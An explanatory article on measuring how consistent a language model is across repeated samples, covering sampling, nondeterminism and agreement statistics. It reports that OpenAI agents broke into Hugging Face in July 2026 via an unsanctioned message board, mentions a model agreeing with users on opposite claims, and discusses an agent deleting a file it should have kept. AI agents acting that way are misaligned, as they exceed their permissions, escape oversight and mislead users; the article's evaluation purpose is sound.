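# Measuring how consistent a language model is with itself across samples

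## What it means for a language model to agree with itself

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots and AI agents write by drawing words from those probabilities, one after another, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency is the degree to which a model's behaviour, or the internal numbers behind it, recurs when a test is repeated. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions of consistency, some of which contradict each other. At least four different measurements are called self-consistency, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

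### From a prompt to a sample

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A user submits a prompt, and the developer usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before it. The model uses all of this text, called the context, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

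*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. Given the context "So long and thanks for", the network assigns scores of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The program picks a word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the next word is "the" with probability .77. If it picks "your", the context is different, so the network produces different probabilities for the next word. Two answers that first differ at one early token can therefore end up very different.

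Temperature is a number, τ, by which the program divides every score u before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 |

Lowering the temperature τ widens the gaps between the scores, and raising it narrows them. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches one, so the program writes the most likely token each time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, greedy decoding produces the same text every time. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, got identical runs at temperature zero with the open model Llama-3.1-70B on eight graphics processors. Commercial services are less consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor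 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set the temperature to zero wherever they could and attributed the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, offer users no temperature setting. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related controls. Anyone studying such a model has to use the sampling settings the company chose. Novikova and colleagues caution that, where users can set the temperature, a high value can inflate inconsistency because it makes the model produce tokens it normally would not.

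A sample is one output drawn at random for a given prompt. A run is one complete execution of a task, which may include reasoning, web searches and the text they return. An instance is one conversation or agent process, with its own context and no access to the others. All instances of a model share its weights, the numbers set during training; Jurafsky and Martin mention a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion such parameters. Prompting changes only the context and the activity inside the network, not the weights. So nothing that happens in one instance can affect another unless a person or a program passes text between them.

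The network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation, by combining the token's list from the layer below with information from the tokens before it. In Llama-3.1-70B, each hidden state holds 8,192 numbers, and there are 80 layers above the initial word lookup. Up to the end of the prompt, the hidden states are the same in every sample, rounding aside, because the model applies the same weights to the same tokens. Randomness enters only when the program draws a token. The hidden states of two samples can therefore differ only after their texts differ, and comparing them before that point will show perfect similarity without measuring the model's consistency.

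### Four kinds of consistency

The simplest check is whether a model gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt again. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about the same scientific paper eight times, each time in a new context window so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Across all 28 pairs of runs, the similarity of the answers averaged 0.664 out of a maximum of 1. No run was an outlier, and every pair scored between 0.631 and 0.700. Similarity varied more by question. Factual items, such as the paper's publication reference, reached 0.921, while questions about what data the paper used averaged 0.750.

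Rewording the prompt is a different test from repeating it, and a model can pass the repetition test perfectly but fail the rewording test. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) isolates the effect of wording by using greedy decoding on each of several paraphrases. This removes random draws, so any disagreement must come from how the model handles the wording. The score is the share of paraphrases that receive the most common answer, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues also separate the two tests, which they call consistency and prompt robustness.

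The measured effect of rewording a prompt depends on what counts as a change in the response. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model gave the same answer to every paraphrase of around 70 to 85 per cent of test questions, and two, three or four different answers to the rest. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer a question correctly but get an equivalent version wrong, and that the reverse also happens in many cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests a smaller effect, based on 20 responses from each of 42 models to each of 30 prompts and their paraphrases. Responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 between responses to the original and to a paraphrase. These results probably conflict less than they seem to, because a test answer either changes or doesn't,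 whereas two long replies can share most of their content and still differ on the point that matters.

Sometimes the rewording carries a hint about the user, and the failure is visible only when two conversations are compared. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that agrees both with a user who suggests that the food additive MSG is safe and with one who suggests that it is harmful. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own. They describe consistency as a relation between several outputs, so inspecting a single output cannot establish it.

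A third kind of measurement compares hidden states, rather than text, at the same point in separate runs. Mehta and Datta had an agent answer each of 100 questions ten times and measured how similar its hidden states were at the fourth step. When the states were more similar, the agent behaved more steadily, in that its runs varied less in length, but similarity did not predict whether the runs would give the same answer (the correlation was −0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance). Similarity between hidden states is therefore not evidence of agreement in the output, or vice versa.

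The last kind of consistency concerns a single conversation. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model can keep a choice fixed over several turns when the choice appears nowhere in the text, for instance after being told to think of a number and keep it secret. The paper calls this latent state persistence. It need not accompany the other three kinds. A model could pick a different number in every conversation and keep it throughout, or it could name seven every time because seven is a popular answer, without having kept a number in between.

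Measuring self-consistency is different from the decoding method also called "self-consistency", in which a program samples many chains of reasoning for one problem, takes a vote among the final answers and returns the most common one. The method aims for a more accurate answer and discards the split in the vote, which is what a measurement of self-consistency reports. The method also relies on the most common answer tending to be right. On 21 of the 94 questions that Mehta and Datta could analyse at the fourth step, at least six runs in ten agreed on an answer but no more than two in ten were correct, so a vote would have returned a wrong answer.

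### Entropy, mutual information and cosine similarity

Three quantities recur in nearly all of this work. Entropy measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. If each outcome has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Ten samples that split five and five between two answers have an entropy of 1 bit. A split of nine to one gives 0.47 bits, and ten identical answers give 0.

Temperature directly changes the entropy. In the four-word example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces it from 1.75 bits to roughly 0.3, with the same weights and prompt.

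Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable, X, reduces the uncertainty about another, Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Suppose two instances of a language model each answer yes to half of a long list of questions. The mutual information between their answers is 1 bit per question if they match on every question, 0.28 bits if they match on 80 per cent, and 0 if they match on 50 per cent.

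Mutual information is also 0 if both instances answer yes to everything, even though they agree perfectly. One instance's answers give no information about the other's, because those were already certain.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, that is, two lists of numbers of equal length. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a,b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

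The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. The cosine similarity of (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 4/5 = 0.8, and that of (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are at right angles, is 0.

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it treats a vector and its double as identical. *Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent* (2026) recommends it for tracking changes in an agent's internal state for that reason, but adds that it does not show whether the agent is correct. Researchers apply it to hidden states and to texts that a separate program has turned into vectors. The 0.664 from the extraction study is a cosine similarity between texts.

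### Reasons for measuring it

Most of the practical interest is in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. Accuracy had risen over that period, but agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Variation is not always a fault. Novikova and colleagues give the example of brainstorming, where a model that returned the same idea every time would be of little use.

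Repeated sampling also helps distinguish misbehaviour that reflects an unintended aim from a blunder. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, a single run cannot show which of the two occurred. Fifty runs can provide some evidence, because a settled tendency will recur, while blunders will mostly vary from run to run. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast as the basis for its measure of error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between samples. The distinction matters for safety work because the two types of failure call for different remedies.

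A model's output may include descriptions of its own behaviour, such as that it would refuse one request and accept another, or that it gets about 70 per cent of mathematics questions right. Pres and colleagues treat the match between such descriptions and the model's actual behaviour as a separate form of self-consistency, which an experimenter can check by making the requests or setting the questions. A weaker test, to be run first, is to ask for the same self-description repeatedly. If the description changes from sample to sample while the behaviour stays the same, most of those descriptions must be wrong.

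A company may run thousands of instances of one model at once, and since they all have the same weights, a weakness in one may be present in all. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board joined in. But these agents were in contact, so they did not arrive at the attack independently.

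### Where recurrence comes from

Agreement across samples is hard to interpret, mainly because it may come from training, the prompt, the sampling settings or the facts being reported. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words, by Jurafsky and Martin's count, and includes instructions on tone and length, so a style shared by a thousand conversations that begin with it could come from the prompt. Sampling settings can also produce agreement. A model that writes "all" 95% of the time at a temperature of τ = 0.1 writes it less than half the time at τ = 1. Agreement can also occur because a question has only one right answer. Eight readings of a scientific paper reproduce its publication reference almost identically, as expected, because the paper has only one.

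A score alone does not show which of these produced the agreement. Mehta and Datta ran into this problem when they compared hidden states across runs. Runs with similar hidden states varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variability. But many of those runs had also retrieved similar documents, and the overlap between documents predicted the variability better, at −0.63. When the researchers controlled for the full text of the documents, the correlation with hidden states almost disappeared. To investigate further, they had to give the runs the same context up to the third step and change only the next instruction.

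## Choosing what to repeat, what to vary and how many samples to draw

An experimenter can rule out some of these explanations before drawing any samples by deciding what to keep fixed and what to vary. These decisions cover the prompts, their surrounding context, the temperature, the rewordings and the number of samples.

### Prompts and fresh contexts

A company may want to measure consistency on only the 40 questions its customers ask most, or it may want to use those 40 to estimate consistency on everything customers could ask. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of error that matter here. Prediction noise comes from which answers are sampled for each question, and data noise comes from which questions are chosen. If the company cares only about those 40 questions, only prediction noise matters. An estimate for all possible questions is also subject to data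 noise, which sampling more answers to the same 40 doesn't reduce.

Vague prompts also produce more varied answers than detailed ones. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, proved this for an idealised model that interprets prompts perfectly and found the same in experiments with real models. Adding irrelevant information to a prompt can increase the variation. A low consistency score may therefore mean that the question was underspecified and the model filled in the missing details differently each time. This makes scores from different sets of prompts hard to compare.

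A recent study of health advice is an example of a full design. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions and asked both models each one 30 times. They then rewrote every question in five ways and asked both models each version 30 times, for 5,400 responses in total.

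Each sample needs its own instance, because a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it. With agents, the context can change without the experimenter noticing. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that stored memories, retrieved documents and the list of available tools are all part of what the model receives, so two runs with the same typed request may not be repetitions. Webpages and databases can also change between runs. Replaying recorded tool results removes this variation, which is right for a test of the model but not for a test of the whole system as customers use it.

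### Samples that are not independent

Most formulas in this field assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. A cache can break that assumption. Some software stores a reply and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, in which case 30 "samples" are one sample copied 30 times. (Services also cache the hidden states of a prompt, which is harmless, because every sample shares them.)

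Reusing a random seed causes a similar problem. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way to run models so that setting a seed for each request gives repeatable text even above temperature zero. An experimenter who forgot to change the seed between samples would get the same text each time, so any model would appear perfectly consistent.

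Researchers sometimes deliberately give several models the same random numbers, so that none has better luck than the others. On a multiple-choice test, *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used this method to reach the same conclusions about which model was better with up to 40 per cent fewer samples. But sharing random numbers invalidates a measurement of agreement. Suppose two models each answer "true" with probability 0.5. Their answers match half the time if drawn independently, but every time if both models answer "true" whenever a shared random number falls below 0.5. Reusing a seed across rewordings of a question has the same effect.

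Partial dependence is harder to spot. If any two samples for a prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n samples carry only as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 50 samples are worth about 8.5.

### Why temperature zero is the wrong setting

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of what a consistency test should measure. If a model answers yes or no in a single token, greedy decoding produces yes every time, whether the probability of yes is 51 per cent or 99 per cent. It is usually better to test the model at the temperature people will use. Dalla Pria and colleagues used a temperature of 1 because it is the default for both of their models.

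Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 temperature-zero replies from a large Qwen model to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed when giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

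Rabanser and colleagues attributed such variation to rounding and server load, which act together. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busy, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the texts then diverge. When the laboratory switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent in LMSYS's version.

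Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a small model they had trained on school mathematics problems. When the model processed questions in batches of 32 instead of one at a time, 53.8 per cent of its greedy answers differed somewhere. In a separate test of 32,640 token choices, batching changed 62, all of them among the 4.3 per cent of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. The rounding differences vanished at certain text lengths. At 512 tokens, batch size made no difference, while at 384 tokens more than half of the steps shifted slightly in batches of 8 or 16. A check at only one length can therefore wrongly suggest that a system is deterministic.

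Commercial models vary at temperature zero too. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) collected 120 outputs from each of three models, 20 per clinical scenario. GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. Counting distinct texts exaggerates the disagreement, because two texts can recommend the same exercise. But the variation can change outcomes. In *WatchPoint* (2026), coding agents attempted the same tasks twice at temperature zero, and 11.5 per cent of tasks switched between pass and fail with one model and 12.7 per cent with another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found such variation across ten identical runs of each agent, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found it in repeated data analyses.

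Rounding also affects samples at ordinary temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, recorded token probabilities over repeated runs and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most. When sampling at these temperatures, the effect of rounding mixes with the intended random draws, and nobody outside the company running the model can separate the two. An experimenter can, however, alternate between prompts and conditions so that a busy hour or an unannounced model update does not affect only one of them.

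### Making and comparing rewordings

A reworded prompt should change the wording and nothing else, which is hard even for a careful writer. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, automated the rewording by having a language model translate each question through two other languages and back into English, then check that the result still asked for the same thing. They generated 500 versions of each question and kept the 50 that differed most from one another. The method depends on the model's check, which may miss a small change in meaning.

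Dalla Pria and colleagues made larger changes. Their five versions told the model to think step by step, compare possible explanations, consider historical cases, analyse mechanisms or update a prior belief. These instructions differ in substance as well as wording, so a different answer would not always be a fault.

Their comparison of repetition with rewording also needs care, because they calculated the two scores differently. For repetition, they averaged the cosine similarity between individual answers. For rewording, they first averaged the vectors of the 30 answers to each version and then compared the averages. Averaging cancels random variation, which raises the rewording score. If individual answers have a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 and wording has no effect, averages of 30 answers will have a similarity of about 0.996. GPT-5 scored significantly higher on rewording than on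 repetition, but this doesn't show that rewording the question changed its answers less than repeating it did. A fair comparison would measure the similarity between individual answers to different versions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an experimenter can draw B samples in total, n for each of m prompts, so that B = m × n. The best choice of m and n depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate.

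The simplest quantity is the overall rate of some behaviour, such as how often a model asks a clarifying question. Two kinds of variance affect the estimate. The between-prompt variance, σ²_b, measures how much the true rate differs from prompt to prompt. The single-draw variance, σ²_w, measures how much individual samples vary for the same prompt. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

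SE = √( σ²_b / m + σ²_w / (m n) )

Say the model asks a clarifying question in 40 per cent of replies on average, with a between-prompt variance of 0.04 and a single-draw variance of 0.2. With 1,000 samples, the options include:

| Prompts × samples | σ²_b / m | σ²_w / (m n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |
| 500 × 2 | 0.00008 | 0.0002 | 0.017 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
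| 20 × 50 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.047 |

The second term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of samples. More prompts reduce the first term, so the most precise rate comes from spreading those samples over as many prompts as possible. One sample per prompt gives a slightly more precise rate than two, but it cannot show whether the model varies on a given prompt, which is what a study of self-consistency needs to measure. With 500 prompts and 2 samples each, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for 20 prompts and 50 samples each. If the 20 prompts are the only ones of interest, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to 0.014.

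Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, recommends a very different division, because he estimates a different quantity. For a yes-or-no question x that the model answers yes with probability p, he defines the self-consistency error as

E(x) = min{p, 1 − p}

which is the chance that a new sample differs from the model's more common answer. If the model says yes 70 per cent of the time, the error is 0.3. Nowak estimates it by putting the observed share of yes answers in place of p, and averages the results over the prompts.

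This estimator is biased when n is small. Take a model that is evenly split, so that the true error is 0.5. Two samples match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value, and adding prompts will not correct it. With 50 samples per prompt, the bias is at most about 0.056. Nowak shows that the expected squared error is no more than

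1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

and that this limit is smallest when

m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π)

For B = 1,000, that means about 20 prompts with 50 samples each. The formula minimises a worst-case limit, and the bias is largest when the answers to a question are evenly split, so a model that is nearly certain on most prompts needs fewer samples on each. The recommendation applies only to this estimator. Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of samples that match, doesn't have this bias and works with two samples per prompt.

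Several other aims require many samples per prompt. One is measuring how often a behaviour occurs on an individual prompt. Two samples can only give a rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, while 50 samples of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.4 give a standard error of 0.07. Detecting rare behaviour takes even more samples. If a model does something in 1 per cent of replies, 50 samples will miss it 60 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Estimates of entropy and mutual information are also biased, and the bias shrinks only as the number of samples grows.

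However the total is split between prompts and samples per prompt, the error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, each with all of its samples. In the example above, treating 20 × 50 as 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.015, less than a third of the correct value.

### Separating prompt, model and sampling

With several samples per prompt, a researcher can go further and ask how much of the variation comes from each source. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 different prompts and 100 samples for each combination. They treated the score of sample r from model m on prompt p as a sum:

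Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's effect and β_p is the prompt's effect. (αβ)_mp covers cases where a prompt suits one model better than another, and ε_mpr is the variation that remains when the same model gets the same prompt again. Each term's share of the total variance was as follows.

| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
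|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt combined | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Sampling therefore accounts for a small or large share of the variation in the same 12,000 responses, depending on what the researchers score. Its share for originality is low partly because each response's score is an average over all its ideas, and some models produced more than 150 ideas in a response. Scores for single ideas would vary more. The shares also depend on which prompts the experiment included. Four of the ten prompts were minor variations, such as synonyms or typing errors, and had little effect on originality. Much of the prompt share came from bigger changes, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. With the same models, an experiment that used only minor variations would have found a smaller share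 for prompts and a larger one for sampling.

Grok 4.1 ranked first on one prompt and eleventh on others. Haase and colleagues cite this result to warn against judging a model from one sample, but it supports using more prompts rather than more samples per prompt, because a thousand samples of the prompt on which Grok came first would still have ranked it first.

Kunievsky and Evans separate a further source, the user's purpose, from the wording. They changed one number or place in each question, such as how many boxes someone wants to move, to create three purposes. Each purpose had 50 wordings, and each wording had 50 samples at a temperature of 1, or 7,500 responses for one model on one question. For a numerical answer v, a purpose I and a wording p, the variance divides into three parts:

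Var(v) = Var(E[v|I]) + E[Var(E[v|p,I] | I)] + E[Var(v|p,I)]

The first part is the variation between the average answers for different purposes, the second is the variation between wordings of the same purpose, and the third is the variation between samples of the same wording. When the answers are categories rather than numbers, an equivalent formula uses entropy and mutual information.

| Question | Model | Purpose | Wording | Sampling |
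|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many trucks to rent for a move | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.805 | 0.023 | 0.173 |
| How many trucks to rent for a move | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.928 |
| Travel time to Sydney | Gemma 3 27B | 0.011 | 0.379 | 0.610 |

The small Llama model shows why the purpose has to vary as well. Wording accounts for under 5 per cent of its variance, but the number of boxes accounts for even less. The low figure for wording is therefore not evidence of robustness, because a model whose answers don't depend on the question won't be affected by its phrasing either.

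Small wording shares need a correction too. Averaging 50 samples leaves one fiftieth of the sampling variance in the average. When sampling accounts for nearly all the variance, this remainder alone produces a wording share of about 0.02, so half of an uncorrected share of 0.04 could be noise.

### Three baselines

The bird flu study reports average consistency scores between 0.93 and 0.97. Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, so two texts whose vectors are at right angles score 0.5. All of the answers were also about one virus, and each set came from a single model with its own style, which could raise the similarity between any two answers. Without knowing how answers to different questions about bird flu would score, a reader cannot tell how much of a 0.95 score is due to consistency.

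Chance agreement is the simplest baseline. If a model gives answer c in a share q_c of all its replies, two unrelated replies match with probability

Σ q_c²

If a model answers yes to 90 per cent of questions, two of its answers would agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, so observed agreement of 85 per cent would be only slightly better than chance.

Long texts have no fixed list of answers, so a shuffled-pair baseline takes the place of the chance formula. The experimenter pairs each sample with one from a different prompt, scores these pairs the same way as the real pairs, and subtracts their score from the real pairs' score. The difference is the similarity that depends on the prompt. For yes-or-no answers, shuffling gives nearly the same figure as the chance formula. For longer texts, it also accounts for similarity in length, layout, favourite phrases and anything the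 system prompt imposes. The result depends on which prompts are paired. Shuffling among 15 bird flu questions removes the effect of the vocabulary they share, whereas pairing a bird flu answer with a recipe would leave that effect in and make the model look more consistent.

The last baseline is how often the model agrees with other models on the same prompts, which accounts for questions that have only one sensible answer. Suppose a model agrees with itself on 92 per cent of pairs, with its own answers to shuffled prompts on 82 per cent, and with other models on 90 per cent. Ten points of its self-agreement depend on the prompt, but only two of those are particular to this model. The rates should be compared prompt by prompt, because this is much less noisy than comparing two overall averages.

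A noisy comparison model can make this baseline misleadingly low. If one model answers yes 99 per cent of the time and another answers yes 60 per cent of the time, the first agrees with itself on 98 per cent of pairs but with the second on only 60 per cent, even though yes is the most common answer for both. Readers can spot such cases if the report gives each model's agreement with itself and its most common answer. High agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

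## Scoring agreement between outputs

To score agreement, the experimenter has to decide which samples count as the same answer. A different rule can give the same samples a much higher or lower score.

### What counts as the same answer

The strictest rule is exact match, which counts two answers as agreeing only if their characters are identical. This works for multiple-choice letters, yes-or-no answers, and numbers in a fixed format. For longer answers it overstates disagreement, since even "4" and "four" count as different.

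A program can check whether two formulas, or two pieces of some kinds of computer code, are logically equivalent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) compared the structure of formulas instead. Six models translated each of 15 software requirements five times, in separate sessions, into a notation for what must always or eventually happen. Two formulas counted as the same only if they had the same structure, apart from the choice of letters and brackets. GPT 5.2's formulas matched in 37 per cent of pairs, the lowest figure of the six, although it was the most accurate model on a single attempt, at 83 per cent. Some of the formulas that didn't match were logically equivalent, so the 37 per cent understates how often its answers had the same meaning. For example, "whenever the alarm sounds, the door is locked" and "the alarm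 never sounds while the door is unlocked" are the same requirement but translate into formulas with different structures.

Ordinary prose needs a looser rule, and a common one is mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as the same if each entails the other, which is usually judged by a language model trained for the task. This rule separates a short answer from a longer one that adds a detail, because "Paris, which lies on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" does not entail the longer answer. Whether they should count as different depends on the study. The model also needs the question as input because, as Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, "London" on its own could mean many things.

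One method replaces the entailment judge with embeddings, which are vectors that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It gathers replies around a representative one and rejects any grouping in which a group is too loose. The cutoff for looseness is the setting that best separated wrong answers from right ones. This suits a tool for flagging errors, but the groups may differ from those a reader would form.

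### Scores for grouped answers

Suppose n samples fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. Three scores summarise the split:

modal share = (largest n_k) / n

pairwise agreement = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

entropy = −Σ (n_k/n) log₂(n_k/n)

If ten samples split six, three and one among three different answers, the modal share is 0.60. The group of six contains 15 matching pairs and the group of three contains 3, out of 45 pairs, so pairwise agreement is 18/45 = 0.40. The entropy of the answer distribution is about 1.30 bits.

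| Split of ten samples | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ten different answers | 0.10 | 0 | 3.32 |

Modal share is the easiest score to explain, but it ignores how the other answers are spread, so three different splits in the table all score 0.60. It also tends to be too high in small samples, just as Nowak's estimate of the error tends to be too low. For a model evenly split between two answers, modal share averages about 0.62 with ten samples, although the true value is 0.50.

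Pairwise agreement, computed with the formula above, estimates the chance that two new samples would match and is unbiased at any sample size. A common shortcut adds up the squares of the groups' shares, which gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 in the example. This overestimates agreement because it also pairs every sample with itself. For ten different answers, it gives 0.10 even though no two agree.

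A mistake in the grouping changes all of these scores. Raveendran and colleagues note that merging different meanings lowers the entropy and splitting paraphrases raises it. If a judge merges the groups of three and one in the example, pairwise agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.47 and entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.97 bits. If it instead splits the group of six into four and two, agreement falls to 0.22 and entropy rises to 1.85 bits.

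The remedy is to have people label a few hundred pairs and compare their labels with the judge's. Suppose the judge misses a share m of the true matches and wrongly accepts a share f of the pairs that differ. If A is the true pairwise agreement, the measured agreement is

A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f

With m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, a true agreement of 0.90 is measured as 0.815, and a true agreement of 0.10 as 0.135. Such errors make consistent models look less consistent and erratic models look more consistent. Solving the equation for A recovers the true agreement if the judge scores each pair separately and has the same error rates on the labelled pairs as on the rest.

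### Semantic entropy and small samples

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a set of samples after those with the same meaning have been grouped together. It comes in two versions. The simpler one uses the share of samples in each group, as in the table. The other uses the probabilities that the model itself assigned to the sampled texts:

p(s) = (total probability of the sampled texts in group s) / (total probability of all sampled texts)

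SE = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The two can differ considerably. If the texts in the groups of six, three and one have total probabilities of 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, the groups' shares become 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.87 bits instead of 1.30. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so without an adjustment for length, a group of short replies can get a larger share than a group of long ones. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, so only the version based on counts can be used with them.

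Small samples bias that version downwards, because they miss some of the rarer answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this with five open models on four sets of questions. They also tested a correction from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when they count species. It starts from f₁, the number of groups that contain a single sample, and estimates how much of the total probability belongs to groups already seen:

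C = 1 − f₁/n

It then shrinks each group's share p_k by C and gives extra weight to rare groups, to make up for similar ones that the sample missed:

H = −Σ C p_k log₂(C p_k) / (1 − (1 − C p_k)ⁿ)

In the example, one group has a single sample, so C = 0.9 and the corrected entropy is about 1.53 bits, up from 1.30. On biomedical questions with ten samples each, the uncorrected formula had a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. The correction reduced this to between 0.96 and 1.31, and McCabe and colleagues' version reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. They treated the probability-based entropy of 100 samples as the truth, so some of the remaining error may come from the difference between the two versions of entropy.

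No correction solves the problem completely. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, explain that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and in their simulations with ten samples, the methods with the least bias tended to have the most random error. The formula above fails when every sample is different, because C is then 0. When every sample is the same, it gives an entropy of 0, like the uncorrected formula, even though ten samples can easily miss a rare answer. Comparing entropy between models therefore requires the same number of samples from each, and pairwise agreement is the safer score when that number is small.

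### Similarity between whole texts

Long replies often don't fall into clear groups. The usual score for them is the mean cosine similarity of all pairs of embeddings e₁ to e_n:

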